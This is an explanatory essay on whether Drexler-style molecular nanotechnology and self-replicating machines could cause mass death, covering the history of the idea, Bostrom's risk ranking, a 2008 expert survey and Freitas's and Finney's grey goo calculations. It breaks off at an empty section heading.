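# Nanotechnology as a possible cause of mass death, and what it implies for controlling dangerous technologies

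## What does "nanotechnology" mean in this debate?

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is about a third of a nanometre across. Since 1986, some writers have argued that a far more powerful kind of nanotechnology than today's, in which tiny machines build things by guiding molecules into place, could kill people on a vast scale. The deaths might result from an accident, a war, or the technology's use by an artificial intelligence more capable than any human. The idea shaped early thinking about the risks of AI. Critics answer that the machines are impossible, very far in the future, or irrelevant.

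The word itself causes a good deal of the trouble, because people use it for three different things.

Ordinary nanotechnology is mostly materials science and chemistry, and hardly any of it involves tiny robots. The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that promotes the field, gives sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers as examples of products that already use it. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as work at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, a definition broad enough to include carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that show single atoms.

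The American engineer Eric Drexler set out his vision of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book starts from the observation that coal and diamond differ only in how their atoms are arranged. Industry melts, cuts and stirs atoms by the trillion. Drexler instead proposed molecular machines that would add atoms to a workpiece a few at a time, in almost any stable pattern, and that could build more machines like themselves.

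Atomically precise manufacturing, or APM, is Drexler's later and narrower proposal. In this version, the small machines sit in fixed rows inside a factory. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), such a factory would take in cheap, simple chemicals made of common elements such as carbon, nitrogen and silicon. It would make large objects from a data file, as a 3D printer does, but it would control where each molecule goes.

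Only molecular nanotechnology and APM are discussed as threats to civilisation. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by a US grant-maker, reports arguments that these two could cause a global catastrophe, but none that other forms of nanotechnology could. A new nanoparticle may turn out to be poisonous, but the amount of it does not grow after it leaves the plant. Drexler proposes a general means of production, which could make weapons as readily as laptops and could also make more of itself.

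Drexler complained, in the post *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, that the word "got hijacked" to fund research into nanomaterials. The National Nanotechnology Initiative had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 US budget, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards APM anywhere. So news of nanotechnology spending or breakthroughs usually has nothing to do with the machines in this debate.

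### The machines and their parts

An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures by mechanically positioning reactive molecules so that they form chemical bonds. This process is called mechanosynthesis.

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes substances in a vessel, where the molecules collide at random, and chooses the ingredients and conditions so that enough of the collisions give the right product. This works well unless the target is a large molecule with many similar sites on its surface. Drexler gives the example of a molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on the outside, where stirring in a reagent will seldom replace one particular hydrogen and leave the other ninety-nine alone. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would hold the incoming fragment against the chosen site. The reference work *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that the push can supply whatever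 energy the reaction needs.

Such a tool has to be stiff, because heat makes everything at this scale jitter. Drexler's scheme requires holding a fragment to within a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom, and a floppy arm cannot do that. The proposed machines would therefore be made of diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded, diamond-like material. In *What is a Nanofactory?*, the Nanofactory Collaboration, an informal research group around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, counts carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire as diamondoid, as well as diamond itself.

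A nanofactory is a hypothetical fixed machine, perhaps the size of a desktop, that carries out APM. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes it as an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, shrunk a million times and running a million times faster. Molecules would go in at one end, small parts would join into bigger parts over several stages, and a finished object would come out. The machine would need electricity, cooling and a feedstock such as natural gas.

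The last term is replicator, a machine that makes copies of itself and whose copies can do the same. Drexler pointed out in 1986, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, that an assembler could not replicate without materials, energy, a set of instructions and something to read them. A nanofactory that could build another nanofactory would count as a replicator, but it would stay in one place and stop if its power were cut. The scenario known as grey goo, in which artificial replicators consume living matter, requires a replicator that can operate in the natural environment and gather its own materials and energy.

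### The ribosome, and where the comparison stops

Cells already contain a programmable molecular machine, the ribosome, which is made of protein and RNA and builds proteins. *Variability in mRNA translation* describes the cycle. The ribosome moves along a strand of messenger RNA, which carries the instructions from a gene, one codon (three chemical letters) at a time. At each codon it waits for a carrier molecule that matches the codon and holds the right amino acid, then links that amino acid to a growing chain. When the ribosome reaches a stop codon, the chain is released. With a different strand of messenger RNA, the same ribosome makes a different protein.

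In bacteria, a ribosome adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* puts its error rate at one wrong amino acid in every 1,000 to 10,000. Drexler relies heavily on the ribosome, and it is enough to answer one objection, that heat or quantum uncertainty must stop any machine of molecular size from working.

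The ribosome example doesn't take the argument much further. A ribosome handles one family of parts, the amino acids, which drift in through the surrounding water. It joins each new one to the end of a chain, so it never has to select a site on a solid surface. The chain then folds into a soft object that fails if it dries out or gets hot. An assembler would have to use many kinds of reactive fragment, turn them in three dimensions and fix them anywhere on a hard workpiece. Drexler himself remarked that no cell makes diamond fibre. The ribosome also can't replicate on its own, because it cannot make its own RNA; the whole cell copies itself. Each device in Drexler's later proposal would perform more than a million operations a second, at least 25,000 times the pace of the fastest ribosome.

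### What Drexler claimed in 1986 and 1992

Drexler's two main books make different claims, and critics of one have often thought they were refuting the other.

Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* for the general public. He said that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers, and that with them "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it". He expected all this within ten to fifty years, and warned that a policy of waiting to see might lead to many millions of deaths and perhaps end life on Earth. One section has the misleading heading "Universal Assemblers"; elsewhere in the book he said that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that APM includes no universal assembler. He also described *Engines* as the less cautious book. In it he considered what people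 might eventually make with machines built by earlier machines, many generations removed from today's tools.

*Nanosystems* (1992) is a technical work, and a more conservative one. Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, begins with the physics (positional uncertainty, errors, the energy that moving parts lose as heat), goes on to bearings, gears, computers and whole manufacturing systems, and ends with ways of getting there. The book argues that a limited set of such systems is possible in principle. Its opening page lists what they could do, and Open Philanthropy reproduces the list. Two of the entries matter most here:

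- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours;
- production systems that can double the stock of capital, meaning the productive machinery itself, in under 10,000 seconds.

The claim about the kilogram depends heavily on the other claim. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If a device performs a million operations a second and each operation adds one atom, it adds 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds. Making the kilogram in that time would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working side by side. No workshop could make that many one at a time, so the machines have to make more machines.

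For risk, the doubling time is the figure that counts. If machinery doubles every $T$ seconds, an initial stock $N_0$ grows after $t$ seconds to

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

With $T$ = 10,000 seconds, one kilogram of machinery that copies itself becomes 2²⁰ kilograms, or about a thousand tonnes, in 200,000 seconds (a little over two days). A factory that makes a kilogram of goods every 10,000 seconds and never enlarges itself would make 20 kilograms in that time. All of the copied machinery could then switch to making something else, so whoever owned the first machine could go from a laboratory sample to an industrial base before anyone else had organised a response. That is why Open Philanthropy worries about weapons made in quantity from "an extremely small manufacturing base".

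The conclusion holds even if the figure is quite inaccurate. In 2015 Drexler suggested that a metre-scale nanofactory could build the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. The Foresight Institute says only that the doubling time would fall to "mere days or less". Even with a doubling time of three days, a millionfold increase takes two months, which is still much faster than the years it takes to build up an ordinary industry.

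The doubling cannot continue indefinitely, though, because each round needs twice the feedstock, power and cooling of the one before. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the energy needed would be similar in scale to that for smelting metal from ore. If it matched aluminium, at about 15 kilowatt-hours a kilogram, the last doubling in the example above, some 500 tonnes in under three hours, would draw nearly three gigawatts. That is the output of two or three large power stations, and somebody would notice it. All of these numbers come from calculation, and nobody has measured any of them on a working device.

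### The soft path and the hard path

The soft path begins with biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. DNA is a favourite material because its strands pair up by a simple rule, so a designer can choose sequences that will bind to each other. *Tetrahedral DNA Nanostructures* traces the idea to a 1982 proposal by the chemist Nadrian Seeman. DNA origami, in which short strands pin a long one into a chosen shape, followed in 2006. A typical flat piece has around 200 separate points where a chemist can attach other molecules, according to Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*. *Pushing the Frontiers* describes a DNA arm, from 2018, that an electric field swings to chosen positions on a platform 55 nanometres square. Drexler prefers this path. He imagines a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules,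 which would work in solution and move in steps of about a nanometre. It would be too flexible to position small molecules, so its users would build a series of better machines, each made with the one before, until they reached dry factories made of hard materials. In the post where he complained about the hijacked word, he concedes that the chain of developments "remains long". Richard Jones, a physicist who also favours soft methods, doubts that they lead to the hard machines.

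The hard path works with stiff materials and strong bonds from the start. Its basic tool is the scanning probe microscope, whose tip can sense single atoms on a surface and push them around; researchers at IBM once used one to spell out the company's name in atoms. Drexler says that soft structures are difficult to design and fairly easy to make, while hard ones are easy to design and, as of 2015, impossible to make. The Nanofactory Collaboration wants to start with diamond, and says that this requires reliable bond-making, a way to put the resulting parts together, millions of assembly lines running in parallel, and the software to design it all. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) describes a similar sequence, from full-sized laboratory instruments to micrometre-scale assemblers, then to nanometre-scale ones, and then to huge arrays. Researchers on this path can now place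 a few carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, as Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*.

No assembler or nanofactory exists. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which has every reason to be optimistic, still calls the nanofactory "proposed". It suggested that complex medical nanorobots might arrive "perhaps by the 2020s", but very little of that decade remains. Shvydun and colleagues identify scaling up as the main obstacle, because larger structures built from the bottom up have more places to go wrong. Drexler's estimate of ten to fifty years, counted from 1986, ends in 2036.

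## How did nanotechnology come to be listed among threats to human survival?

The fear of machines that copy themselves is older than nanotechnology and the computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces ideas about self-reproducing and evolving machines back to before the 1940s. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites writers who worried about such machines in every decade from the 1910s on. One of its examples is Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories left over from a war keep using up the planet's minerals because the survivors cannot tell them the war has ended.

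The physicist Freeman Dyson was one of the first scientists to raise concerns about self-reproducing machines. McCray (2015), in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, recounts that Dyson went back to a visionary 1929 book by the crystallographer J. D. Bernal for a lecture he gave at Birkbeck College in London in May 1972. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a self-reproducing machine was possible in theory. Dyson (1972), in *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, assumed that engineers would build one during the twenty-first century. He said that a single "egg machine" with the right program would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He also warned that this technology, if used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster".

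Dyson gave the disaster that one sentence, then turned to the benefits. His machines also had little in common with Drexler's. They were made of iron, aluminium and silicon and used sunlight and rock, and he assumed that people would always control their programs. He thought people might limit their use on Earth to protect the scenery or the ecology, and send them to work on the Moon, Mars and among the asteroids. Few people can have read the lecture at first, since Birkbeck printed it for private circulation. The astronomer Carl Sagan reprinted it in 1973 as an appendix to a book about extraterrestrial intelligence.

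### From space colonies to a mailing list

Drexler also started with space, taking part in NASA's summer studies on space colonies as a student in the 1970s before turning to molecular machines at the end of the decade. *Engines of Creation* changed Dyson's picture in two ways that matter for risk. First, the replicators were as small as bacteria and could live on the same materials as living things, so they would compete directly with plants and microbes. Second, an accident could start the disaster, even without an unwise decision by whoever was in charge. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler warned that dangerous replicators could be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop", at least if nobody had prepared.

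The year the book came out, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, whose members both promoted the technology and worried about it. They discussed regulation throughout the 1990s and produced a set of safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000.

Most of the people who took up the idea were not chemists. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), a debate with Drexler in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, describes a Nanotechnology Study Group that students had formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a few years earlier. Its members were computer scientists. They assumed that some version of the machines would work, and discussed how the machines would affect medicine, industry and war, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, supervised Drexler's doctorate at MIT.

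In the 1990s much of this discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute ran for transhumanists, people who hope that technology will remove the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Drexler, Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, among the list's notable members. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts Yudkowsky and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg among the most active participants of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Nanotechnology came up often enough to have its own subject-line tag.

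A list of members proves only that these people were in contact, and some of them had probably read *Engines of Creation* before they joined. Still, the overlap explains why early writing on AI risk discusses molecular machines so often, and why some of its writers hoped to build AI before anybody built nanotechnology. The overlap also means that the warnings came from enthusiasts. The extropians wanted the machines for medicine and for much longer lives, and both their hopes and their fears depended on the machines working.

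### From rogue replicators to war, 2002 to 2008

Bill Joy's magazine essay of 2000 brought worries about nanotechnology to a wide public. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) included nanotechnology in an academic classification of threats. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. He called the sudden extinctions "bangs" and listed eleven kinds in rough order of probability.

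Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first on the list, followed by nuclear war and then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth, and the accidental release of replicators, or "gray goo", sixth. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom.

Bostrom ranks nanotechnology first because, he argues, mature molecular nanotechnology would allow bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. Someone who wanted to end human life could release them. Such a robot "seems considerably easier to develop" than a worldwide defence against it, so attackers would probably have the advantage for a time. Policing would be difficult then because, unlike nuclear weapons, the technology needs no rare isotopes or large, recognisable plants. Even if a defence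 against small attacks arrived in time, states could still arm against each other, and each would have a reason to strike first.

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the claim that attack is easier than defence, but he offered no calculation to support it. Later in the same paper, he listed the relative difficulty of attack and defence among the things we would like to know.

He ranked accidents lower because engineers can guard against them. They can design devices that don't replicate themselves, keep the devices sealed in, or make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He added that the line between accident and intention can blur. Engineers can build nuclear reactors that could not destroy the world, but nuclear technology also led to missiles on hair-trigger alert, which could be launched by accident. An army might use nanotechnology in ways that carry a similar risk.

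Bostrom said he meant the order more as "a basis for further discussion" than as a firm claim. He also defined risk broadly. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk of its time because nobody could then be sure. The ranking reflects what one philosopher could not rule out, so nanotechnology could deserve first place in 2002 and still turn out to be impossible.

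The argument had changed by the time Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, of a small group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote the nanotechnology chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). They thought almost nothing called nanotechnology posed a threat of this size, except molecular manufacturing, their term for the nanofactory of the later proposals. They thought its two greatest dangers by far were a world war fought with weapons from nanofactories and domination by governments that owned the factories. The chance of one or the other before 2100, they wrote, "appears to be high".

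Replicators played little part in this. According to Phoenix and Treder, work on molecular manufacturing appeared to carry no risk of creating free-living replicators by accident, because a nanofactory contains almost none of the parts a replicator would need. Drexler had come to agree, and in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". Someone might still build replicators on purpose. Phoenix and Treder saw no commercial use and no significant military use for them, so the remaining potential builders were irresponsible hobbyists, blackmailers and apocalyptic sects. They did not rule out a global catastrophe caused by such people.

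Nanotechnology stayed on the list, but the main reason for listing it changed. Bostrom had ranked the malicious release of replicators first and an arms race second, while six years later the case rested mainly on the arms race. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that people had settled on the conclusion before they had reasons for it. A defender could reply that both versions assume whoever has the technology can make almost anything, quickly and in quantity, and that the main reason changed because people had thought harder about which use was worst.

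Phoenix and Treder also gave dates, which makes their forecasts easier to check than most. They thought it technically plausible that molecular manufacturing would arrive before 2020 if someone began a programme costing $100 million to $1 billion in about 2010. Nobody started one, so the missed date doesn't refute them. But they also wrote that a delay until 2040 or 2050 "does not seem plausible", because general progress in nanoscale technology and computer modelling would make the work fairly easy well before 2030. That forecast did not depend on a special programme, and with three years to go no nanofactory exists. They said that if the delay did happen, other technologies would by then have achieved many of the same things, and molecular manufacturing would matter less.

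They called for careful scrutiny of the argument that a nanotechnology arms race must be unstable, because people who wrongly believe it may attack each other needlessly.

### The survey of July 2008

The book came out at a conference on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reports that Bostrom believed it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of such dangers. In an informal survey, the organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

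| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, civil wars included | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
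| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as the most likely causes of extinction, at 5% each, and thought the weapons more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people. They thought a nanotechnology accident was a tenth as likely as the weapons to cause extinction. Bostrom's paper and the Phoenix and Treder chapter also rank weapons above accidents.

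Writers on existential risk have quoted these numbers ever since, but the numbers are weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but did not give a total or say what the respondents worked on. The survey covers, at most, the people who attended one conference and chose to fill in a form. They had come because they already took such dangers seriously, and they had just been listening to each other. Yudkowsky was among the first speakers. In their abstract for *Small Machines, Big Choices*, on the conference's website, Treder and Phoenix warned of an arms race leading to global war.

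Averaging many guesses improves on a single guess only if people guess independently and their mistakes point in different directions. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) object to conference surveys in general because respondents can easily influence one another's answers, and averaging won't remove a bias that everyone shares. They rated simple opinion surveys medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty and for usefulness.

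Another problem is that Sandberg and Bostrom left out anyone who skipped a question, though they admitted that some of the skips may have meant "zero". If a third of the forms had a blank that meant zero, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the remaining answers, which might be well under 5%. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to rate a danger as more probable when it is split into named parts. Listing nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately on the form encourages this bias.

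Oddly, the table's median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is higher than its median for extinction by all wars together. Perhaps respondents expected terrorists to do most of the killing, or different people answered the two questions, or nobody checked one answer against the other. The form also had no question about how likely it was that anyone would build molecular nanotechnology by 2100. Someone who thought the machines almost certain to arrive but fairly safe could therefore give the same 5% chance of extinction as someone who thought them improbable but deadly.

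A few days after the conference, Sandberg (2008) wrote in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, that nearly all the disagreements there had been about probability, and that asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". The survey is decent evidence of what this community feared in the summer of 2008, but it provides almost no evidence about nanotechnology itself.

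### Why these readers found it credible

The idea was attractive partly because no known law of physics ruled it out. Drexler used only established science to ask what someone with better tools could build, a method he called exploratory engineering. His model was the British Interplanetary Society, whose members argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. In 2008, Phoenix and Treder still wrote that "no substantial error has yet been found" in Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

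A sceptic could answer that physics also permits many things that nobody will ever manage to make. Garfinkel pointed out in 1990 that nobody can prove that a thing cannot exist. If a chemist showed that one of Drexler's structures would fall apart, Drexler could draw another and ask about that one. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, said that some of the structures in Drexler's mechanical computer couldn't possibly exist. Drexler replied that the ring in question is unstable when it can bump into others of its kind, which would never happen inside a machine, and he reported that Danheiser agreed with this over the telephone. Drexler may well have been right about the ring, but nobody had made the part, so no test could settle the argument. A book in which nobody has found an error is weaker evidence than a working machine.

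Biology seemed to offer the missing proof. Besides the ribosome, there were whole bacteria, which copy themselves from simple ingredients, sometimes in under an hour. To readers who came from computing this looked decisive, because something of the same general kind already existed and only the design was in question. Garfinkel replied that nearly all proteins serve a single purpose, and that each one depends on most of the cell to make and regulate it. Drexler answered that an assembler's arm could use a small set of specialised tools with a standard handle, as factory robots do, and build complicated things through a long series of simple steps. That plan is reasonable, but cells don't work that way, so their existence doesn't show that it would succeed.

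Exponential growth made even one small machine that could copy itself look dangerous. Programmers, who had watched computing power double every couple of years, did not find this strange.

The arithmetic is sound, but it starts from the first copying machine and doesn't show how long building one will take. The growth also needs energy. Phoenix had estimated that a simple nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram it made. He and Treder called this comparable to refining aluminium, though it is about thirteen times as much. At that rate, doubling 500 tonnes of machinery to a thousand in under three hours would take about 36 gigawatts, compared with just under three at the rate for aluminium. Phoenix and Treder expected nanofactories to make their own solar collectors. If these turned a fifth of full sunlight into electricity, that doubling would need about 180 square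 kilometres of them. A sceptic could have argued in 2008 that the growth would slow once it was big enough to see from the air, and a defender could have replied that a few hundred tonnes of weapons might be enough to cause mass death.

The people and ideas associated with nanotechnology also made it more credible. Someone on the Extropians list in 1998 could read Drexler, Minsky and Hanson in the same week, saw that clever people took molecular machines seriously, and encountered the idea alongside superintelligent AI as part of a single picture of the coming century. Each idea made the other more plausible. Phoenix and Treder thought that computers from nanofactories would probably lead to artificial minds, while Bostrom expected that an uploaded human mind that had improved itself enough could quickly perfect nanotechnological designs.

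Agreement among a few dozen people who read one another's posts should count as a handful of opinions at most. The chemists and physicists best placed to object were mostly absent. When Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to people in those fields, many laughed, and others refused to comment because they wanted nothing to do with what looked to them like science fiction. Drexler explained the shortage of chemists among his readers by saying that they are scientists and study what exists, whereas computer scientists are engineers at heart and used to technological revolutions. That explanation has some merit, but hardly anyone on the mailing list had ever had to find out whether a particular carbon atom would detach from the tool holding it, and a revolution in software tells you very little about that.

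## Could self-replicating machines run out of control and consume living things?

The grey goo scenario rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

- someone can build a replicator about the size of a bacterium that works outdoors, away from any factory;
- it can live on common natural materials, which in practice means living things;
- it can outcompete the organisms that already live there;
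- nothing stops it in time.

In 1986 Drexler thought all four could hold, at least if nobody prepared. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he imagined inedible artificial "plants" that would crowd out real ones, even with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

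### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler got from one machine to a ruined biosphere in days by doubling. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his worked example. He allowed a billion atoms for a replicator with its arms, tape reader and computer, and supposed that it could place a million atoms a second. One copy then takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If the copies did nothing, the original would have 36 of them to show for ten hours' work. If every copy starts copying too, the population doubles 36 times:

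$$2^{36} = 68{,}719{,}476{,}736.$$

That is about 69 billion machines, which together would weigh only around 1.4 milligrams if they were mostly carbon. Another 30 doublings, which would take a little over eight hours, would bring the total to more than a tonne. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

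The replicators in this example float in a bottle of the chemicals they need, which someone has already made and purified. Some of those chemicals supply energy, so the machines don't have to find it elsewhere. Nothing in the bottle eats the machines or competes with them for the chemicals, and their heat dissipates on its own.

The same arithmetic applies to bacteria. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can double every 20 minutes in a rich broth. At that rate, the descendants of one cell would also outweigh the Earth in under two days. This has never happened, because the food runs out, waste builds up, and viruses and other microbes kill the cells. The doubling example shows only how fast a replicator could grow if nothing limited it. To produce grey goo, Drexler's machines would have to escape the limits that hold bacteria back, and the example gives no reason to think they would.

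### What the waste heat allows

Bill Joy's essay and the arguments that followed it led to the first serious attempt to quantify those limits, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Freitas, then a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the environment, and asked how quickly machines could convert all the carbon in living things into more machines.

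He first assumed nearly ideal conditions for the replicators. He estimated that the simplest one able to live on biological material would have about 70 million atoms, making it about as heavy as the smallest viable cell, and that it might copy itself in 100 seconds. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23% of it carbon. If the machines had unlimited energy and cooling and were spread evenly over their food, the descendants of one replicator would use up all that carbon in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

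Then he looked at what would slow them down.

Rock is nearly useless as fuel for self-replicating machines because it contains so little energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock gives less than a millionth of a watt, while the machine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts for the same volume. This rules out the popular scenario in which the machines consume the whole planet. Living matter would suit them better because it supplies both carbon and fuel.

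Replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would also need about a month to reach the far side of the world. Freitas did not treat this as a firm barrier, since there could be many outbreaks at once, but an accident would presumably start in one place.

Some chemical elements are also scarce. Sulphur made up between 3.7% and 8% of the weight of the published designs Freitas examined, but it makes up only 0.2% of a human body and even less of the Earth's crust. A machine that had to collect that much sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. A copying time of 100 seconds would then become more than an hour, which is slower than *E. coli* in broth. Freitas thought that a careful choice of materials could avoid most such shortages.

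The limit he considered most important was heat. He took from Drexler's *Nanosystems* an estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would give off about 100 megajoules, if the designers had not made low waste a priority. This is about 28 kilowatt-hours, or nearly twice what it takes to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. The Earth already has to radiate away all the sunlight it absorbs, and it can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. In Freitas's model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the balance is

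$$P_{\text{sun}} + P_{\text{machines}} = 4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4,$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, $T$ its average surface temperature, $\sigma$ a physical constant, and $\varepsilon$ a number close to one that describes how well the surface radiates. If we choose a temperature, the equation gives the most power the machines can release without exceeding it. Dividing the heat of the whole job by that power gives the shortest time it can take. Freitas worked this out for the last doubling, in which the machines go from half the biosphere to all of it.

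| Average surface temperature | Warming in the model | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 4°C | about 19 months |
| 27°C | 19°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | 39°C | about 6½ weeks |
| 100°C | 92°C | about 12 days |

Exponential growth therefore stops early. If the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and the world warms to 27°C and no further, they reach the heat limit at 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms. At that point they amount to a hundred-thousandth of the mass of living things and give off more than a quarter as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. After that they can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months, compared with less than half an hour without the heat limit.

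Machines made of sapphire could perhaps tolerate a hotter world, since sapphire does not soften until about 1,800°C, but the living things they would consume could not. Water boils at 100°C, and wood can catch fire at little more than 200°C.

Freitas considered whether the oceans could absorb the heat. They have the capacity to take in all of it while warming by only a hundredth of a degree, but the machines would release it where they were feeding, mostly on land, under a thin layer of still air that conducts heat badly. If none of it escaped, the heat from burning the whole biosphere would warm the machines and their food by about 5,000 degrees.

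He took 4°C of warming as roughly the point at which climate scientists would notice at once. From this he calculated that the goo would take about 20 months to consume all living matter, which is the best-known figure in the paper. A faster goo would be hotter and easier to detect. He estimated that nature could replace between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year, so a much slower goo would have to contend with regrowth. He concluded that every scenario he had examined would allow early detection, and hence a defence, if people kept watch. He also called for a moratorium on building machines that forage for themselves.

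The heat limit is sound, and it rules out the two-hour scenario. The 20-month estimate is much less reliable. Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas's times can be reproduced only by applying it to every kilogram of living matter, most of which would end up as sludge. The total would then be about 5 × 10²³ joules, yet Freitas says elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Machines powered by biomass cannot give off five times the energy it contains, so his times are too long by a factor of at least five.

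### Finney's objections

Within weeks of the paper's appearance, the American programmer Hal Finney responded to it in a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, and he accepted the calculations but did not think they made grey goo a manageable problem.

He found the 20-month scenario absurd. It assumes that the goo avoids detection by growing slowly enough to limit warming to 4°C, but people would also notice the destruction of a city like New York. If the goo would be noticed anyway, there is no reason to expect it to grow slowly, so the warning time might be far shorter.

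The answer also depends almost entirely on the 100 megajoules. Freitas put the figure for plants at 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and reported that Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had chosen 100 because early machines would be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every sort of living thing. Finney replied that the result then holds only for early machines. He said that at the theoretical optimum the process could finish in minutes, and he mentioned a figure of 76 seconds. That goes too far, because the 76 seconds comes from a part of the paper that ignores heat and has each machine copy itself in one second, which Freitas called "probably unachievable".

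Finney's best point is that Freitas imagines far more advanced machines for defence than for attack. Freitas writes as if finding the goo were the hard part, and he assumes that the defenders' machines would then deal with it. In one of his illustrations, a fleet of microscopic machines enters every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year to look for intruders. Finney observed that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology anyone could imagine, while the attackers in the same paper "can't manage to operate even as efficiently as green plants". He thought goo could have destroyed the world several times over long before anyone had such a fleet. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy objected that a shield of that kind would itself be "outlandishly dangerous".

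Freitas's analysis is more reassuring about accidents than about weapons. Somebody who designs a replicator to do harm can aim for efficiency, and Finney is right that Freitas's figures offer little comfort in that case. An escaped machine would have whatever efficiency its builders happened to give it, and it would start in one place, where people could see the damage. Freitas also wrote that replicators able to eat the biosphere are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because they would take long and deliberate work to design.

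### Why a factory cannot escape

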